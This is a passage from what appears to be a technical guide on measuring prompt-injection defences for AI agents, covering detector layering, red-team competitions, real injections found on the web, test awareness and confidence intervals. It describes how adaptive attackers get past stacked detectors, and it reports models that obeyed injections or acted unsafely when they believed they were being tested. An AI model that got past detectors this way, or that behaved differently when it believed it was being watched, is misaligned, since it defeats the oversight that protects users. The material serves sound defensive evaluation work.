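Sonnet 5 with thinking was the most robust model without probes, but the probes helped it so little that Fable 5.1 was more robust once they were added. Sonnet 5 may already resist the attacks that the probes recognize most easily, leaving mostly attacks that are harder to detect. The probes may also work less well with Sonnet 5 for technical reasons. In either case, using a miss rate measured with one model to predict the result with another would give a badly wrong answer.

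One layer can also affect what reaches the next. A warning from the content detector may make the agent more careful, which would lower the success rate below the product. A blocked agent may try another route to the same goal, giving the action detector several chances to make a mistake. The fallback is a more extreme case, because one classifier swaps out the model that the other safeguards protect.

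An adaptive attacker can weaken the protection further. Suppose one text in ten gets past the first detector and one in ten gets past the second. An attacker guessing at random would need about a hundred tries to get past both. An attacker who learns which detector stopped each text, and can keep what passed the first while changing the rest, may need only about twenty. So the detectors could look independent in a replay and still give much less protection against an attacker who searches for new texts.

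The browser test can't settle the question for auto mode. Without safeguards, 29 attempts succeeded, and with both layers on, none did. If each layer missed 20% of working attacks, we would expect about one success if their misses were independent and about six if they missed the same attacks, so zero successes would be evidence against complete overlap. But if each layer missed only 2%, we would expect less than one success even with complete overlap. The miss rates are unknown because the test didn't run each layer alone. The true success rate with both layers on could also be slightly above zero, even though none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded.

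To check the claim, a tester needs several hundred attacks that work on the unprotected agent. Running them with both layers in shadow mode shows how many each layer misses and how many both miss. The tester should compare these counts within each scenario as well as overall, because a mixture of easy and hard cases can look like a shared weakness in the detectors. Replaying the attacks in all four configurations, with the active layers set to block, would then reveal effects that don't appear in shadow mode, such as an agent trying again after a refusal. The attacker should also search for new attacks against each configuration, with the same budget each time. If the replays fit the product rule but the new search against both layers succeeds far more often than the rule predicts, the attacker has found texts that exploit weaknesses in both.

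Clean tasks should also be run in all four configurations, because false alarms can overlap too. In the inbox example, the content detector alone prevents 40 tasks from being completed, and the action detector alone prevents 20. Together they prevent 55, which would happen if five of the tasks set off both detectors. Such overlap reduces the number of additional clean tasks a second detector disrupts, whereas overlap in missed attacks makes that detector less useful.

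## Checking whether simulated attackers stand for real ones

Running the inbox agent with its detectors on and off shows how well the detectors work against the attacks the tester supplied. Real attackers may have different skills and goals, and less patience. A result has external validity if it also holds in real use. No test inside the simulation can establish this, but testers can look for the most important differences between the simulation and real use and work out how each one biases the results.

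### The DARPA evaluations

Security researchers faced this problem long before anyone tested AI agents. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared systems that watch network traffic for break-ins, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Real traffic would have exposed private data, so the laboratory simulated the network of an Air Force base and attacked it. Lippmann, Haines and colleagues report in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* that the 1999 test included more than 200 attacks of 58 types, and that false alarms stayed below ten a day.

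McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), objected that nobody had checked whether the detectors would raise as many false alarms on real traffic. Real networks carry a lot of odd but harmless traffic, such as malformed packets and sudden floods from faulty software, and McHugh found no sign that the simulation included any. The simulation also had too little traffic. On the busiest of the four days McHugh examined, the simulated base carried about 51 kilobits per second, while a university building with about 100 workstations averaged 500. If false alarms grow in proportion to traffic, ten a day in the simulation could mean a hundred a day in that building.

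The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. The 1998 data contained 64 probes, in which an attacker looks for weak points, and 114 attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine. On real networks, probes were by far the most common attack, so an overall detection rate from the test would not carry over. McHugh accepted that experiments often need artificial conditions, but held that the experimenter must show that these conditions did not affect the outcome.

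*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) showed how much simulated traffic can inflate a detector's score. Mahoney and Chan built a deliberately useless detector that read a single byte from the first packet of each incoming connection. It recorded which values occurred in attack-free traffic and later raised an alarm at any new value. When the byte came from the sender's address, the detector caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms, about as good as the best systems in the original evaluation. It caught none of the attacks after Mahoney and Chan mixed in real traffic from a university server.

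The detector had worked in the simulation because the attack-free traffic came from only 29 outside addresses, so a new address was a good sign of an attack. The real server received connections from 24,924 addresses, and new visitors were normal. The simulated attack packets also differed from harmless ones in a counter that drops by one at each router, probably because the laboratory had generated the two kinds of traffic on different machines.

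Differences like these, called artifacts, come from the way the simulation was built. A detector can use them to recognize the simulation's attacks without recognizing attacks in general. Mahoney and Chan also tested more serious detectors. One, LERAD, detected 87 attacks in the simulated traffic and 30 in the mixed traffic. They judged 49 of the 87 detections and 25 of the 30 to be legitimate, based on how each attack worked. Mixing in real traffic therefore removed most of the spurious detections, but also about half of the legitimate ones.

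A simulated inbox can have artifacts too. Suppose a language model wrote the harmless messages, each with a greeting and a signature, and a program inserted the attacks into messages that have neither. A detector trained on this inbox could score well by flagging messages without signatures. The risk is greatest when developers train a detector or set its threshold in the same simulation they use to test it. A detector built elsewhere is less likely to exploit the artifact, but its measured false positive rate may still be wrong if the harmless mail is tidier than real mail.

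Some simulators add harmless events that resemble attacks. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company whose employees sometimes work late at night, log in while traveling or mistype their passwords several times. It tests AI agents that investigate break-ins, not agents facing injection attacks. The agents found 82–88% of the evidence of an attack, but only 61–72% of what they reported was genuine. Tripling the look-alike events lowered the genuine share only from 69% to 67% for the one type of agent tested this way, so adding more look-alikes doesn't necessarily make a test much harder.

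### Five ways a simulated attacker can mislead

Artifacts affect the background as well as the attacks. The attacker can also be unrepresentative in at least five ways, and the usual direction of the bias depends on the measure:

| Problem with the simulated attacker | Measured recall | Measured attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | Usually too high, because crude attacks are easy to recognize | Too low |
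| Too strong | Too low if the attacker practiced against the detector; otherwise uncertain | Too high |
| Too uniform | Too high if the detector knows the repeated technique, too low if it doesn't | Too low if the system resists the repeated technique, too high if it doesn't |
| Wrong goals | Too high for a detector of actions if the goals are conspicuous, too low if they are harmless | Too low if the goals are easier to resist than real ones, too high if they are easier to achieve |
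| No cost of being caught | Uncertain, because the attacker sends both obvious attacks and harmless experiments | Often too low over attempts, too high over scenarios |

The factor in the last row affects the attack success rate in two opposite ways. Half-finished messages, like those in Microsoft's mail challenge, lower the share of attempts that succeed. But an attacker who loses nothing by failing can keep trying until something works, which raises the share of scenarios with at least one success.

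These problems don't change the false positive rate on clean tasks, which depends on the harmless data. A tester with an excellent simulated attacker could still repeat the mistake McHugh criticized.

### The Gray Swan competition

A public competition reduces some of these problems, because many people bring different ideas. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American government institutes. The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. The attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and, usually, keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. In one scenario, an agent was checking for urgent e-mail, and the attacker had to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read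 and leave the message out of its summary.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. Participants could test an attack before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of submitted attacks succeeded. The 3.2% rate includes these trial attempts and the 12.8% rate leaves out most of them, so neither corresponds exactly to a real attacker's success rate.

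Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model. Of about 12,000 attempts against it, 0.5% succeeded, and participants broke 13 of the 37 scenarios. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% of 19,600 attempts succeeded, and participants broke all 37 scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with little sign that participants were running out of working attacks when the competition ended.

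The success rates were lower because attacks also had to stay hidden to count. The agent carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 53% of those also passed the check of its final answer, giving a success rate of 8.5%. This rate understates how often the model obeyed, and it leaves out some real harm, since a user whose deadline message disappears is harmed even if the agent mentions it.

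#### A benchmark made from successful attacks

Dziemian and colleagues turned the successful attacks into a benchmark of 2,679 saved texts. For each pair of model and scenario, they sampled up to nine successful attacks, without selecting for those that worked on several models. They then ran the whole collection against every model in the competition and two others, including Gemini 3 Pro.

Models from the competition are at a disadvantage on this benchmark because it includes attacks developed against them that had already succeeded. The effect can be large for a robust model. The benchmark includes 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, and attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time. The 44 attacks therefore account for at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes against Opus 4.5. Without the 44 attacks, its attack success rate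 would fall from 2.5% to 1.7% or less.

This disadvantage can't explain every difference. The saved attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on Gemini 3 Pro 16% of the time. At most 369 of them (nine for each of 41 scenarios) came from attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 369 had worked on it again, removing them would only lower its rate to about 36%, still more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's. But participants could also adapt attacks that worked on one model to use on another, so the remaining attacks may still suit Gemini 2.5 Pro better.

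How well an attack works on other models also depends on which model it originally beat. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time against the other models, but none of the benchmark's attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. Most of the benchmark's attacks came from weaker models, so a low score for a new model may mainly show that it resists attacks that never worked on robust models. Reporting a separate score for attacks that had beaten robust models would make the result more informative.

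Gray Swan has continued to hold competitions with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the developer Reflection, reports further rounds in 2026, the latest in August. It also describes a three-week public competition in which people attack agents in the software that companies deploy. This removes one gap between simulation and real use, since attacks have to get past the product's own safeguards.

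### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

In the study by Nasr and colleagues, human testers beat the automated search, but they had the advantage of being a large group. Such a group is also likely to try more varied ideas than a single program.

Even a large group of participants can produce repetitive attacks. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the competition's attacks into 27 strategies, with an average of four strategies per attempt. They also looked for successful texts that were nearly identical. The largest set contained 63 texts, all written by one participant, that had worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Counting these as 63 independent discoveries would make the attacks seem more varied than they were.

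Automated attackers may repeat themselves even more. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both searched for attacks on 560 pairs of user task and attacker goal from AgentDyn. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, published in November, Zorz (2026) reported that a model in the study trained on a larger number of successful attacks became easier to hijack than one trained on fewer.

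Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and produced 7,132 successful texts. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. He et al. trained one copy of the model on each set of texts, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without obeying the attack. They then tested both copies on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks not used in training, and reported the result for whichever attack did best.

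| Model and training method | Scenarios lost after training on PISmith's attacks | Scenarios lost after training on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct actions | 5 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of correct actions | 8 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

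PISmith's larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences were only one or two scenarios. Even the difference between 19 and 11 could plausibly be due to chance. Zorz also notes that the researchers chose these 40 pairs because simple attacks on the unprotected Qwen model had already worked on them, so the rates apply to known weak spots. The results are good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defense, but only weak evidence that it makes the defense worse.

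He and colleagues tried to measure the repetition directly. A language model described how each successful attack redirected the agent, and a statistical method reduced these descriptions to a small set of recurring techniques. Another language model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well those techniques explained attacks from a separate family. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B leveled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. When they rewarded an attacker for successful attacks that its earlier techniques could not explain, the score reached about 0.60. The measure depends on a language model's judgment and on one family of comparison attacks, but it supports the idea that RL-Hammer and PISmith mostly reworded attacks they had already found.

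Measuring variety by wording can be misleading. RL-Hammer's developers found that their attacker earned a diversity reward by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another automated attacker, reports the diversity of techniques as a separate result, whereas most earlier injection attackers were designed to succeed and to need few tries.

Repeated use of one attack technique in a test can raise or lower a detector's measured recall. Suppose a tester has 1,000 attacks, of which 900 use one technique and the other 100 are spread over nine other techniques. A detector that recognizes only the common technique has a recall of 90% over all attacks, but 10% when recall is averaged over techniques. A detector that misses only the common technique has a recall of 10% over all attacks and 90% averaged over techniques. Reporting both averages and the recall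 for each technique shows the distortion.

### Injections on the real web

Simulated injections can be compared with those people have planted on the real web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for phrases typical of injections. They added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines and confirmed 15,387 injections by a partly manual review. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

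Their goals were very different from those in most agent tests. Some injections had more than one goal, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Goal | Confirmed injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted content from reuse | 4,093 | 27% |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 20% |
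| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The attackers' goals in AgentDojo, by contrast, include sending money and leaking private information, and the Gray Swan scenarios focus on similarly serious harm. The typical injection on the web is closer to a website owner's protest against automated visitors. A detector may correctly flag a copyright notice addressed to AI systems as an injection, but blocking the page could harm the user more than the notice would. Testers need to decide in advance whether such defensive instructions count as attacks.

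The study also tested how often the real injections worked when models summarized pages. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest success rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept more of its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Testers who convert every page to plain text may therefore make an attack more effective than it would be in a product that keeps the structure. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the source code, so an agent that reads only visible text would never receive them.

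Google searched several monthly versions of the same archive and reported similar findings in April 2026. Most injections were pranks, advertising, guidance for AI summaries or attempts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at data theft were less sophisticated than attacks that security researchers had already published. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not report how many there were.

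Both searches looked for known phrases, so they could easily miss an attack written as ordinary information. In the study by Khodayari and colleagues, many of the search phrases were orders meant to replace the AI system's task, which partly explains why 99% of the injections found openly tried to do this. Neither search covered private e-mail, where an attacker can write to one victim without leaving anything on the public web.

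The phishing messages that Barracuda found and the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot are closer to the inbox agent's situation. EchoLeak shows that data theft is a realistic goal, even though attackers on the web rarely have it. A few cases can't show how often attackers attempt such thefts or succeed.

The web data can help estimate the base rate. In Common Crawl, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in every 124,000 addresses searched. If an agent visited pages at random, about 7% of the alerts from a detector with 95% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate would be real. This estimate is only a rough starting point, because the search missed some pages with injections, so their true share is higher, and agents don't visit pages at random.

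Only 43% of the matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were real injections. Google likewise found that simple searches mostly turned up research papers, blog posts and other writing about injections. The harmless data should therefore include such writing. For example, a simulated inbox should contain a few security newsletters that quote attacks, since a user may well ask for a summary of one.

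### When the model suspects a test

The agent may also behave differently because the simulation looks like a test. The measured attack success rate will be too low if this makes the agent more careful, and may be too high if the agent treats the environment as a game with no consequences.

*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, provides some evidence for the first effect. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of the runs in which the model suspected an evaluation were unsafe, compared with 39% of its other runs. Two other open-weight models showed the same pattern. But the suspicion was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference. An obviously dangerous task may both look like a test and be easier to refuse. In one run, a model concluded that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusing might be correct, but carried out the dangerous action because it guessed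 that the test required it.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for the opposite effect. Across 37 open-weight models, describing a harmful request as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. Most of the models could tell tests from real use better than chance, but even the best was far from reliable, with an AUC of 0.714. The study concludes that no single score for test awareness can predict how safely a model will behave in deployment.

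In injection tests from the Gray Swan competition, 63 nearly identical texts described the interaction as a simulated environment with its own control panel. They worked on nine models, which fits the idea that a model may obey more readily if it believes nothing is real. However, the texts also made false claims of authority, so the result doesn't show which part made them work. SecurityBrief reports that in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, one model suspected it had reached the open internet but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.

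More realistic tests can reduce the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared handcrafted tests with tests that imitate a model's actual deployment. In the deployment-like tests, three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use, much closer than in the handcrafted tests. A difference of up to 2.6 times is still large when the rates are supposed to match. The measures also capture only the suspicion a model expresses, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

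How to fix the suspicion depends on its cause. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. It uses records of the institute's own work with a coding agent as examples of real use. For the inbox agent, a tester can replace invented names and empty folders with more realistic ones, but a request that would be strange in any mailbox will remain suspicious.

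### What a permissive attacker can support

Simulated attackers who know the agent's instructions and can try hundreds of texts are usually justified as a deliberate stress test. They may seem unrealistic because most injections on the web are crude, but defenders can't choose who attacks them, and the attackers of 2025 are a poor guide to later ones. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to reduce costs.

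The reply is convincing when the aim is to find weaknesses, since a weakness is real even if the attacker needed help to find it. Failed attacks can also be reassuring. If a capable attacker who knows the defense fails after hundreds of tries, a real attacker with less knowledge and fewer tries will probably fail too, provided they have the same kind of goal and can write in the same places.

The resulting success rate is harder to treat as an upper limit on the danger. In the Gray Swan competition, participants saw the conversation that came before the attack and knew the exact action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the 0.5% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 averages all attempts, including many failed experiments. Saved attacks that had succeeded against the model worked again at least half the time, so someone who already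 has one would do far better than 0.5% in the same scenario. Participants also could not follow up in a later turn, as a patient attacker might.

Testing against a permissive attacker also doesn't show how many incidents to expect, because that depends on how often people attack and what they want. A detector that a determined attacker can evade may still stop most of the crude injections on the web, and whether it is worth using for that depends on how often it raises false alarms. It seems best to test against both a strong attacker and a collection based on real injections, and to report the two results separately, because an average would describe neither kind of attacker.

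### Checks an evaluator can run

Testers can hold out whole families of attacks when they train a detector or choose its threshold. A random split would put rewordings of the same attack on both sides, so a family should include every text that uses the same main technique. Similar texts by the same person should also stay together. If recall is 95% on familiar families and 60% on held-out ones, 60% is the better guide to recall on a new kind of attack.

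Testers can likewise hold out the place where the attacker writes. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs 13 models through AgentDojo's four environments and applies the same scoring to two attack surfaces, so a tester can see whether the ranking of models depends on where the attack appears.

A comparison with human testers is most useful if they and the automated attacker get the same scenarios, information and number of tries. The evaluator can then compare their success rates and the detector's recall on each set of attacks, and sort the successful attacks by technique. If people often succeed with techniques that the automated attacker never used, its attacks are too narrow, even if its success rate is higher. A few skilled testers working on a small number of scenarios may be enough to find a large gap, but they won't measure a small one precisely.

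To replay a real incident, the tester rebuilds it in the simulation with harmless data and a destination that the tester controls. The attack should stay where the real attacker put it, in the same format. Moving it from a page's hidden comments to the body of an e-mail, for example, would change how likely the agent is to read it and to obey it. Failing to stop a known incident is serious, but stopping one is weaker evidence, because the developers may have trained the detector on that attack.

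Testers can also check for artifacts by training a simple classifier to tell simulated harmless data from real harmless data. For the inbox agent, they would need a sample of real messages from users who have agreed to this use. They train the classifier on part of each set and test it on messages from other mailboxes. An AUC near 0.5 means this classifier found no usable difference, although a more capable one still might. An AUC near 1 means the sets differ clearly, and testers can look for the artifacts in the words or other features the classifier relied on.

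Some differences between simulated and real messages, such as which companies they mention, may not affect the detector. The tester should therefore run the detector on both sets and compare the false positive rates, which is the check that McHugh found missing from the DARPA evaluations. If the detector flags 0.1% of simulated messages and 2% of real ones, the simulated rate is useless for predicting interruptions, regardless of the classifier's results.

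A second classifier can look for artifacts in the attacks. The tester removes the planted instructions and checks whether the classifier can still tell the attacked messages from the clean ones by their length, sender, date or formatting. Mahoney and Chan's one-byte detector uses the same idea. Some differences may be genuine, since strangers do write from unfamiliar addresses, but the tester has to remove any that come only from the program that inserted the attacks.

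Mahoney and Chan recommended keeping the simulated attacks and adding real background traffic, because they thought attacks were easier to simulate than normal network activity. Testers can likewise add real mail to their simulations if privacy rules allow it. They should then also plant attacks in copies of the real messages. Otherwise, every attack will be in a simulated message while most harmless messages are real, and the detector can again score well by recognizing which messages are simulated.

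## Stating the uncertainty and deciding whether the system is safer

Even a realistic simulation with a varied attacker has a limited number of scenarios, and a different set of similar scenarios would give somewhat different rates. This is easiest to forget when the result is zero. In Anthropic's browser test with auto mode on, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of 110 scenarios. At 95% confidence, the true rate over similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.7%.

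To find this limit, suppose the attacker can break a share *p* of all such scenarios. The chance of breaking none of *n* scenarios drawn at random is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the upper limit is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call the approximation on the right the rule of three. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces it to 1983 work by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

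| Scenarios, none broken | 95% upper limit | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 82% |
| 54 | 5.4% | 58% |
| 110 | 2.7% | 33% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% |

A system that loses one scenario in a hundred would get through a test of 110 scenarios without a loss a third of the time. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had no losses in 129 scenarios, which puts the upper limit on its loss rate at 2.3%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, set a tolerance of 20% in advance and counted a result of 0 of 20 as a pass only because its upper limit, 13.9%, was below that tolerance.

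These limits are one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, about 3.3% for 110 scenarios, so testers should say which kind they report. Both kinds assume that the scenarios are a random sample of those the operator cares about. Anthropic picked its browser scenarios by hand, so "similar scenarios" means others that the same people would have picked.

Kaur also calculates how many trials are needed to decide whether to release a system. Suppose someone considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying unnecessarily, and starts with even odds between a harm rate of 1% and one of 0.5%. They would need 915 independent trials with no harm before releasing it. After 110 such trials, the odds would favor the safer rate by only 1.7 to 1.

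How strongly a failed attack suggests that a system is safe also depends on the attacker. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe systems, a failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, however many texts the attacker tried, because each text depends on the results of earlier ones.

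### Why repeated attempts add less than they seem to

Anthropic ran ten attempts in each browser scenario. These attempts share the same page and user task, so an agent that resists the first will probably resist the others for the same reason. In the runs without safeguards, the 29 successful attempts fell in only 10 scenarios, but they would have been spread over about 26 if every attempt had had the same chance of success. The data therefore don't justify putting all 1,100 attempts into the formula, which would give a limit of 0.3%. The limit of 2.7% counts scenarios, so it doesn't depend on how similar the attempts within each one are. It also covers the rate over attempts, because the average share of successful attempts can't exceed the share of scenarios with at least one success.

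Successes clustered even more strongly in the coding test. With probes on, 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and the attacker broke 18 of the 40 scenarios. If every scenario had had this success rate, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts would have been 1 − 0.9795^200, or 98.4%, and the attacker would have broken about 39 scenarios.

The average of 2.05% therefore describes most of the scenarios poorly. It corresponds to about 164 successes in 8,000 attempts, all in 18 scenarios, where the average success rate was 4.6%. In each of the other 22 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed.

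Clustering also widens the margin of error. If the 8,000 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the average would be 1.7% to 2.4%. Treating scenarios as the independent units gives an interval of at least 1.3% to 2.8%. That minimum assumes the successes were spread evenly over the 18 broken scenarios. If one scenario accounted for most of them, the margin would be about 3.6 percentage points instead of 0.7. The published totals don't show which case is closer to the truth.

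Testers who have the counts for each scenario can calculate the interval by resampling whole scenarios, a method called the cluster bootstrap. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, describes the steps:

1. For each task, compute the success rate over its repeated runs.
2. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many tasks as the original set. Some tasks will appear twice and others not at all.
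3. Average the rates of the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as the interval.

For a rate over scenarios, the value in step 1 is simply 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did.

The correction can be large. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran fifteen tasks five times each and found that intervals computed over tasks were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those computed over attempts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a threefold difference on a reading test in which many questions share a passage. Ahmed and Abbas's 10,200 runs used only 15 stimuli, which is an extreme case of the same problem.

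The right unit to resample isn't always obvious. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports a 23.6% success rate for one attack on AgentDojo, with an interval of 21.0% to 26.4%, based on 949 pairs of user task and attacker goal. But those pairs include only 97 different user tasks, and an agent that is easy to hijack with one goal during a task may be easy to hijack with several others during the same task, so the interval is probably too narrow. A cautious tester would resample by user task and by attacker goal separately, and report the wider of the two intervals.

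The bootstrap fails when no attack succeeds, because every resample is also zero and the interval has no width. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports two defended agents that resisted all 105 injections but gives no interval. The formula for zero successes still works there and gives an upper limit of 2.8% if the injections are independent. Another option is an explicit statistical model. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US standards institute NIST, recommend models that estimate how difficult each test item is and how much of the variation comes from the items.

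If testers can afford more runs, new scenarios usually help more than new attempts. For *n* scenarios with *K* attempts each, Miller gives

variance of the average = (variance between scenarios + variance within a scenario ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

Extra attempts shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, where difficulty varies evenly from trivial to impossible, going from one attempt to six cuts the variance by 5/9, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than 2/3. Measuring what a persistent attacker can do still requires more attempts, because the number of attempts is part of what is being measured.

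### Comparing two detectors fairly

Anthropic's computer-use test shows how easily chance can decide which model ranks as safer. Two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5, a difference Anthropic calls indistinguishable from noise. The two successes against Fable 5.1 were in different scenarios, while all five against Opus 5 were in the same one. Fable 5.1 looks safer if we count successful attempts, but counting the scenarios in which an attack succeeded reverses the ranking.

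A fair comparison gives the attacker the same budget against both detectors. Allowing the same number of attempts may not make the budgets equal, because an attempt costs more for some attackers than for others. *AutoPI* allows one version of its attacker up to 601 attempts per scenario, but only 350 when it compares attackers at equal cost on another benchmark. The attacker should also search for new attacks against each detector, because saved attacks put the detector they were developed against at a disadvantage. For the same reason, Anthropic now reports results on Gray Swan's benchmark only for models that the competitions didn't target.

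Both detectors should also have the same false positive rate or leave the agent with the same benign utility. *PVDetector* (2026) set its own detector and the rival detectors that need a threshold to a false positive rate of at most 1%. This is fair in principle, but the paper used only 100 harmless queries to set that rate. One false alarm in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%, so the detectors' true rates may have been quite different.

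Equal benign utility is the better basis for comparison when testers can measure it, because detectors with similar false positive rates can block different numbers of tasks. In Liu's results on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, ProtectAI's first detector flagged 5.1% of harmless tool outputs and would have blocked 6.8% of tasks. Meta's first Prompt Guard flagged only 4.8% of harmless outputs but would have blocked 9.3% of tasks, because its false alarms were spread over more tasks.

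Finally, both detectors should face the same scenarios, and the analysis should use the difference within each one. Suppose testers run an old and a new detector in 200 scenarios, with these invented results:

| | New detector: scenario lost | New detector: scenario held |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector: scenario lost | 20 | 17 |
| Old detector: scenario held | 5 | 158 |

The old detector loses 37 scenarios (18.5%) and the new one 25 (12.5%). If the results are treated as two separate samples, the difference is 6 points with a 95% interval from −1 to 13, so the new detector might be no better. The paired analysis uses the 22 scenarios in which the results differ, 17 of which favor the new detector, and narrows the interval to between 1.5 and 10.5 points. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some scenarios being hard for both detectors. If scenarios share a user task, testers should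 keep them together here too. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) averages the paired differences within each task before computing the interval. It reports an interval that includes zero as "no detected difference", which is a weaker claim than saying the two systems are equally good.

### Plotting attack success against utility

The choice is easier to see on a plot with benign utility on the horizontal axis and attack success rate on the vertical axis, where the best systems are at the lower right. A detector tested at several thresholds forms a curve. If the attacker is adaptive, each threshold needs a new attack search. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one.

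CaMeL and a newer system called ELBA both resisted all 105 injections, so the comparison between them depends on utility. Without an attack, one of the paired intervals for ELBA's advantage in completed tasks ran from −7.4 to 34.1 points, so ELBA may not have been better. Under a direct attack, all the intervals were above zero, and the lowest ran from 7.9 to 26.0 points. ELBA therefore dominates CaMeL on a plot of utility under attack, but the evidence for its advantage without an attack is weaker.

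One defense's apparent dominance over another can depend on very few tasks. In the *AutoDojo* results for GPT-4o-mini, ProtectAI was better than PIGuard on both axes, but its lead in benign utility was only two of 57 user tasks. Plotting the intervals along both axes keeps readers from making too much of such gaps.

A detector that dominates another on one dataset may also fail to do so on other data. When Liu set every detector to a false positive rate of 1%, Horizon-Labs caught more injections than any other detector on AgentDojo (82.2%) and τ-bench (100%). On BIPIA, an older benchmark of e-mails, tables and code, it caught 37.7%, while PIGuard caught 95.1%. The detectors' rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated. An operator should therefore make the plot with the agent's own tool outputs.

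### A decision with invented numbers

If neither detector dominates, the choice depends on what attacks, lost tasks and alerts cost. All figures in this example are invented. An operator of the inbox agent is choosing between two detectors:

| | No detector | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, over attacked tasks | | 95% | 80% |
| End-to-end success, over attacked tasks | 20% | 3% | 1% |
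| Clean tasks with a false alarm | | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Detector A misses only 5% of attacks, but three in five of those work. Detector B misses 20%, of which one in twenty works. A successful attack costs $3,000 on average. Every alert stops the user's task, which costs $6, and takes a reviewer's time, which costs $4. If *f* is the share of tasks that contain an attack, the expected cost per task is

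*f* × (end-to-end success × $3,000 + recall × $10) + (1 − *f*) × false alarm rate × $10

For 100,000 tasks, this gives:

| Tasks with an attack | No detector | Detector A | Detector B | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
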